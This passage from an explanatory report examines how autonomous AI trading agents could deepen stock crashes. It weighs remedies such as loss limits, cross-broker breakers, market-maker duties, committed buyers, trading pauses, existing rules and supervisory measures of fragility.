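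The loss limit has a similar flaw in a crash. Once the price falls to $97, the limit bars every agent that bought at $100 from trading, even if the agent has cash and estimates that the shares are worth more. Only agents without a losing position can still buy, just as the discount is becoming attractive.

A broker could instead block an agent's sales after a loss but still let it buy up to a fixed amount without borrowing. The owner could still sell by hand. Neither Wang and Saxena nor Kohli tested this kind of limit. It would be riskier for owners than a full halt, since an agent that doubles its position at $95 in a company worth $80 loses $15 on each new share.

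It also wouldn't guarantee enough buying. Gemini's buy orders averaged 109 shares, so 400 Gemini agents placing one such order each would buy 43,600 of the 220,000 shares in the larger outside sale.

Timing would also matter for these buyers. Suppose 400 agents can each afford 250 shares. If they buy evenly over the five minutes of the outside sale, they absorb 333 shares a second and the discount settles at about $5. If they all buy in the first minute, they briefly push the price above $100, run out of money and leave the value traders to absorb the remaining sales at a discount of about $9. Staggering their purchases would therefore help more than simply allowing them.

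### Staggering across firms

A broker can assign delays and limits to its own customers, but it can't see whether another broker has chosen the same ones. It also has little reason to make its customers wait, because those with later slots get lower prices if agents at other firms sell immediately.

Agents might try to coordinate among themselves. On one message board in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, seven agents announced that they would sell part of their holdings in the chipmaker TSMC at prices from $482 to $495. Three said they had chosen higher prices than the others so that the group wouldn't sell all at once. But this only spread out sales after a rise in price. All ten agents on the board also set stop orders to sell if the price fell, and these were all between $438 and $442, with eight at $440.

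Kohli proposes that a supervisor or a shared market utility add up the agents' trades across platforms and trigger the participation breaker for all of them. Platforms wouldn't have to reveal their own totals. In a simplified example, platform A's customers are selling 40 units and platform B's are selling 10. The platforms agree on a secret random number, say 25. A adds it and reports 65, B subtracts it and reports −15, and the two reports add up to the correct total of 50. The system would also add random noise to the total to hide any single client's trades.

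With 10 million clients, the breaker reduced the tail loss by 41% despite this noise, the same as with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it reduced the tail loss by only 24%, and false alarms restricted trading on an additional 23% of days. Robinhood has roughly 150,000 agentic accounts, which is much closer to the smaller number. A looser privacy setting would work better at that size. With 100,000 clients, it reduced the tail loss by 39% and added false alarms on fewer than 3% of days.

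## Capital, trading duties and supervision

Even if AI agents sell more slowly and in smaller amounts, the original seller still has too few buyers. In the larger outside sale that Wang and Saxena simulate, limiting the price fall to 5% takes nearly $10 million of extra purchases, and somebody must have that money ready before the crash begins. Market makers with a duty to bid could supply some of it, as could investors with cash, central banks and perhaps an AI agent funded for the purpose. Regulators have done more to block faulty orders than to ensure that someone will buy in a crash.

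### Market makers with a duty to bid

Exchanges give registered market makers advantages such as lower fees, and in return the firms must keep bids and offers in the order book. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, some met this duty with stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent that they never expected anyone to accept. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned stub quotes later that year. For most of the day, a market maker in a large company's shares must now bid within 8% of the best bid, usually for at least 100 shares.

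This duty does little in a crash because it depends on the current best bid, not on fundamental value. When the best bid is $100, a bid of $92 is close enough, but once the best bid has dropped to $80, so is a bid of $73.60. A bid for 100 shares would also absorb only a tiny part of the 220,000 shares in the larger outside sale.

The New York Stock Exchange's specialists had a stronger duty in 1987. They had to buy when other buyers were scarce, to keep price changes orderly. Even so, many of them were net sellers on 19 October, and some had no buying power left by the close. Market makers can't keep buying once their capital runs out, even if they have a duty to. EU rules allow for this by suspending market makers' duties in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility in most instruments on a trading venue.

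A duty large enough to matter would be expensive. Suppose a market maker always had to bid $98 for 10,000 shares. That ties up $980,000, which costs $78,400 a year if capital costs 8%. If the firm earns 10 cents on each share it buys and resells, it must buy and resell about 3,100 shares a day to cover this cost. In small companies' shares, some firms would stop making a market or widen their spreads, so investors would pay for the protection even on ordinary days. *Frenemies at the gates* (Jackson, 2026) describes the growing importance of principal trading firms, which are specialist electronic market makers. A stronger duty would fall largely on them.

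### Cash reserves and investors without debt

An investor could instead set cash aside and spend it only in a crash. In the larger outside sale, the extra purchases at around $95 would cost about $9.5 million and earn roughly $500,000 once the price returned to $100. If holding cash instead of shares costs 4% a year in lost returns, the reserve costs $380,000 a year and breaks even only if such a crash happens in about three years out of four. One reserve can cover many companies if they crash at different times, but in a market-wide crash the investor would need it for all of them at once.

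A group of New York banks tried something similar on 24 October 1929. Their bids for leading shares steadied the market, and the Dow Jones index ended the day only about 2% lower. The index fell nearly 13% the following Monday and nearly 12% on Tuesday, and the banks did not buy enough to stop the decline.

Investors without debt never face a margin call, and some follow a rule that makes them buy as prices fall. Suppose a fund has $60 in shares and $40 in bonds, and its rule is to keep 60% in shares. If shares fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 and needs $56.40 in shares. It has $54, so it buys $2.40 more. In the earlier example of portfolio insurance, a client who also started with $60 in shares had to sell $12 after the same fall. Offsetting one insured client of the same size therefore takes five such funds.

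Norway's government pension fund, which invests the country's oil income, kept buying shares during the financial crisis as it raised its target for them from 40% to 60% of the fund. It lost 23% in 2008 and gained nearly 26% in 2009. The Norwegian state could accept the loss because it didn't need the money soon, but few owners are in that position. Funds like this tend to adjust their holdings over weeks or months, so they help in a slow crash but are too slow to help in a fast one. An AI agent could apply the same rule every few minutes, buying when its shares fall below their target. The rule is safer for a broad index than for one company, since it buys regardless of why the price fell.

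### Central-bank purchases

A central bank can't run out of its own currency. In September 2022, UK pension funds that had borrowed to invest in government bonds (gilts) had to find more collateral as gilt prices fell, and the gilts they sold to raise it pushed prices lower still. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day. The yield on 30-year gilts, which falls when their price rises, dropped by more than one percentage point on the day of the announcement. By mid-October the Bank had bought £19.3 billion, less than a third of the £65 billion it had first said it might buy. The promise to buy was probably responsible for much of the recovery in prices.

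Gilts are easier to value than shares because the government has fixed their payments in advance. Hong Kong's monetary authority took a larger risk in August 1998, when it spent HK$118 billion on shares in two weeks to defeat speculators. It later sold them at a profit, but the public would have borne any loss.

Rescues also create moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A fund that expects the central bank to buy has less reason to keep spare cash. After 2022 the Bank tried to limit this by recommending that leveraged gilt funds hold enough to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. AI agents could learn to expect rescues by reading about past ones. They might then spend their cash early in a fall, leaving more for the central bank to buy. Central banks are also unlikely to step in when the shares of one small company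 crash, which is where today's agents could do the most damage.

### An AI agent funded to buy

An AI agent could be a committed buyer if it had its own money, no debt and a mandate to buy below its estimate of value. Breeden asks whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Giving such a goal to a customer's agent would create a conflict, because the purchases that most help the market may also be the most likely to lose the customer's money. A separate fund financed by a small fee on trades would avoid this conflict.

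Nobody seems to have tested an agent like this. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and Saxena, who doubled the demand of their value traders. After a false report of an accounting investigation, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 93% of runs with the original demand and in none with the doubled demand. With 400 agents, every run still crashed. In theory, steady purchases at the doubled rate should have kept the discount to around $3, but the agents sell in blocks of 300 shares that sometimes arrive together.

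Those value traders also know exactly what the share is worth. Suppose real bad news lowers the value to $92, but the committed buyer still believes in $100 and buys as eagerly as the value traders do. The price settles halfway, at $96, and the committed buyer takes 320 shares a second from the value traders. After five minutes it owns 96,000 shares and has lost $384,000. A spending limit of $5 million for each company would reduce the loss to about $208,000, but it would equally limit the help the buyer could give in a genuine forced sale.

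The opposite danger is that false news could persuade the agent not to buy. All three models often traded in the wrong direction when given the false commentary described earlier. Several committed buyers that estimate value in different ways would be safer than one large fund relying on a single model.

### What a trading pause can do

Exchanges can pause trading to give buyers time to arrive. In the US, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) keeps the price of a large company's shares within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

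Wang and Saxena added LULD to their simulated market. It never triggered a pause, either in 300 runs of the false report with 200 or 400 agents or in 1,500 runs with four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The agents' sales arrive over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band falls along with the price. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96, so the price never reaches it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%, compared with about 9.6% without LULD.

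In the larger outside sale, selling is faster and trading paused twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 12.9% with LULD, compared with 17.3% without it. The price falls 9.2% even without agents, so LULD removed more than half of the additional fall caused by the agents. It didn't reduce the 9.2% fall caused by the outside sale itself.

The simulation leaves out the main argument for a trading pause, which is that new buyers may arrive during it. Its value traders are always present, so they don't need extra time. A real agent that takes four minutes to decide can decide once during a five-minute pause, but it may decide to sell.

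Market-wide circuit breakers halt all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020. On three of them the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on the fourth it recovered to a loss of about 5%. Kohli calls such breakers necessary but late. They also give traders who fear being locked in a reason to sell before the limit is reached, and a fall in one small company's shares never triggers them.

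### Duties that already apply

Regulated firms must already use some of the controls that academic trading designs lack. Wang and Saxena point to SEC Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to block any order that exceeds preset credit or capital limits. An EU regulation, RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Ren and colleagues explain that the regulation also requires these firms to test algorithms before use and monitor them in real time.

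These rules limit the harm a faulty agent can do, but none of them adds buyers. A kill function can even remove some, because it cancels a firm's unexecuted orders, including its bids.

The rules fit language models imperfectly. Testing an algorithm before use relies on the tested version continuing to behave the same way, but a vendor can update a hosted model at any time. US bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. The EU's markets regulator, by contrast, holds a firm fully responsible for any algorithm it gets from someone else. Firms may also be slow to comply with the rules. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch or failure-reporting procedure for their AI models.

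### Why officials see little danger yet

The Bank of England has said more about trading agents than most authorities. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. Hall still named herding as something to watch, Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized this approach as "wait-and-see". The Bank rejected that criticism in an April 2026 letter and said it was running simulations and would test agents for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

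The main reason to think the present risk is low, which Breeden gave in her June speech, is that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for less risky tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly, and that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents. The remedies she raised included a market-wide kill switch for a meltdown caused by faulty models.

A survey in October by the Bank and another UK regulator supports her account of current use, though it covers financial firms in general. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results:

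| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The figures count firms, so they don't reveal how much money the agents control or how much of it is in trading.

Hall sounded more worried by November. On the 11th, he gave a talk called "Principals and Agents" at a workshop on quantitative finance, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed. He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee still judged that important financial functions made limited use of agents, Business Quarter reports, but it wanted safeguards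 to grow along with agents' authority.

The forced selling officials can already observe comes from hedge funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that many of them use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds, and that their sales probably contributed to a rise in French bond yields that autumn. The effects on other markets were limited.

A single share can be at serious risk even when the risk to the whole market is low. Wang and Saxena calculate that in a market five times as deep as their main one, 1,500 agents selling on the same false report would cause a crash. They note that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But the average account is far smaller than a simulated agent's holding, so it would take about 26,000 accounts, or 18% of the total, all fully invested in the share. So many accounts are unlikely to be fully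 invested in most companies, though this is less unlikely for one that many agents have just picked.

International work has concentrated on other dangers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of major economies, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, mostly about how each firm runs its own systems, including management oversight and testing. In August the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 countries that the risks of frontier AI would cross national borders, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. But the blogger elmerdata points out in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that the Board's letter to the G20 that month was about cyberattacks and did not call autonomous agents a systemic risk.

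In the US, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June 2026, including some about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokers.

The Bank's simulations are part of *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The project puts language models in charge of simulated portfolios and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less correlated. It was still under way in June. It could be especially useful if it also recorded the discount at which each agent starts to buy and how much cash that agent has left by then.

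### What supervisors could measure

Monitoring the danger by counting how many agents use each provider may miss most of it. Research at the ECB, the euro area's central bank, found that different types of algorithm can have very different effects on financial stability even when they have the same goals and surroundings. Kohli tested several measures of the danger in 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen features. He calculated each measure from the first two and a half years and used it to forecast the tail loss over the next two and a half. The R-squared is the share of the variation in tail losses that a forecast explains, and a negative figure means it did worse than guessing the average.

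| Measure | R-squared in markets not used to fit the forecast |
|---|---|
| Kohli's fragility index | 0.56 |
| Volatility of the agents' combined orders | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Similarity of the agents' opinions | 0.12 |
| Correlation between agents' orders | 0.01 |
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |

Correlation alone does badly because it ignores size. A thousand small accounts that always trade together hardly move the price of a large company. Provider concentration still matters for a different purpose, because it determines how many agents a fault in one model can affect.

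Kohli's index is roughly

price impact × daily volatility × √(volatility of agents' combined orders) ÷ (1 − loop gain),

where the orders are in days of normal trading volume. Suppose the price-impact factor is 1, daily volatility is 1%, and the agents' combined orders typically vary by a quarter of a day's volume. Without any feedback, the index is 0.5%. A loop gain of 0.06 raises it only to 0.53%, and in Kohli's tests the index did equally well without the loop gain. If the agents' combined orders become four times as variable, the index doubles.

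The forecasts are useful for ranking markets but not very precise. They were wrong by 0.39 percentage points on average, while the median tail loss was 0.87%. The test also favored the forecasts, because Kohli derived the index from the same model that generated the markets. In a real crash, the price impact could be several times what a supervisor had estimated on calm days.

A supervisor can calculate the effective number of independent traders from totals alone. Scale each agent's orders so that they have a variance of 1, add them up every day, and find the variance of the total. Then

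effective number = (number of agents)² ÷ variance of the total.

If 1,000 agents traded independently, the variance and the effective number would both be 1,000. If the variance is 400,000, they count as only 2.5 independent traders. Brokers could add up their totals privately, as with Kohli's participation breaker. Even with the strictest privacy setting and only 100,000 clients, the added noise changed the estimate by 0.2%.

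Measures of herding show only whether traders disregard private information to follow the market, which is how Lee (2026) defines herding. The models that Hansen and Lee tested relied mostly on their private information, but agents that all read the same false story can still sell together without herding. Outside a laboratory, a supervisor can't see what each agent privately believed.

A supervisor could compare positions to see which owners are likely to lose money at the same time. In August 2007, this comparison could have shown that hedge funds with separate models held similar shares. To predict forced sales, the supervisor would also need to know each owner's debts and risk rules.

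No one yet has such data for AI agents across firms, and Kohli notes that data on agents' combined orders do not yet exist at scale. Ren and colleagues point out that order records include what an agent traded and when, but not which model made the decision or why. Brokers could start by labeling each agent's orders with its model and any automatic rule that triggered them.

Even complete order records would not show which agents could buy in a crash. Two groups of agents may have traded identically all year, while one has spent all its cash and the other still has 30% of its money free. To tell them apart, a supervisor would need to ask brokers how much their agents could still spend without borrowing or breaching a risk rule. It could then run copies of those agents through a simulated crash to find out how much of that money they would use.
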